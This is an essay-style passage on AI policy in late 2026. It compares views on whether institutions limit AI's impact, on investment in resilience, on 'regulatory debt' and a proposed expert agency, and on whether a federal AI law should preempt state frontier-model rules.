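A scheduled review is probably the most useful of the four, if the law also requires companies to supply the evidence. The University of Oxford critique argues that nobody can separate the effects of Google's removals from those of the GDPR without more data from Google. An AI law could require developers to record what compliance costs them, which releases it delays, and which dangers the required tests find.

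### Three positions in late 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, chart views about AI by their answers to two questions: whether AI will transform society, and whether slow-changing institutions, such as companies, professions and regulators, will limit how quickly that happens. They answer yes to both. The paper develops an idea from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI with electricity and the internet.

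Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They want to find out whether better institutions could make testing faster, perhaps partly by simulating it on computers. On this view, the benefit lost to a rule isn't fixed, because a well-run agency can provide the same protection with less delay.

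They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want much more investment in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whichever model the attacker used, and protecting it doesn't delay any AI product. But the hospital or the taxpayer usually pays for it while the developer keeps the profit, so resilience works best alongside liability or a levy on developers.

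Ramzanali and Lenhart worry that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they stretch laws written for other purposes instead of passing new ones, much as programmers build up "technical debt" through quick fixes that make later changes harder. The export controls that the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026 are an example. Ramzanali and Lenhart think rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary but leave older problems with data collection and market power unsolved. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

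The unfinished privacy policy of 1997 supports their diagnosis, but it doesn't show that a single agency is the right remedy. An agency with such broad responsibilities would take years to build, and its rules could apply to many of the small firms that the app study suggests a law should spare. It should therefore start with a few duties aimed at the largest companies.

The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, would accept a federal AI law if it replaced the states' rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that differing state rules have already been costly and confusing for other digital technologies. The concern is reasonable, because each new set of rules adds fixed costs that small companies are least able to afford. But the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar so far, and a developer can usually satisfy all three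 by following the strictest.

A national law could also do harm if it cancelled the states' protections and put little in their place. National rules make the most sense for the training and testing of frontier models, since a developer can't easily train a different model for each state. States could still set their own rules on how chatbots treat their residents, which would let researchers compare the results.
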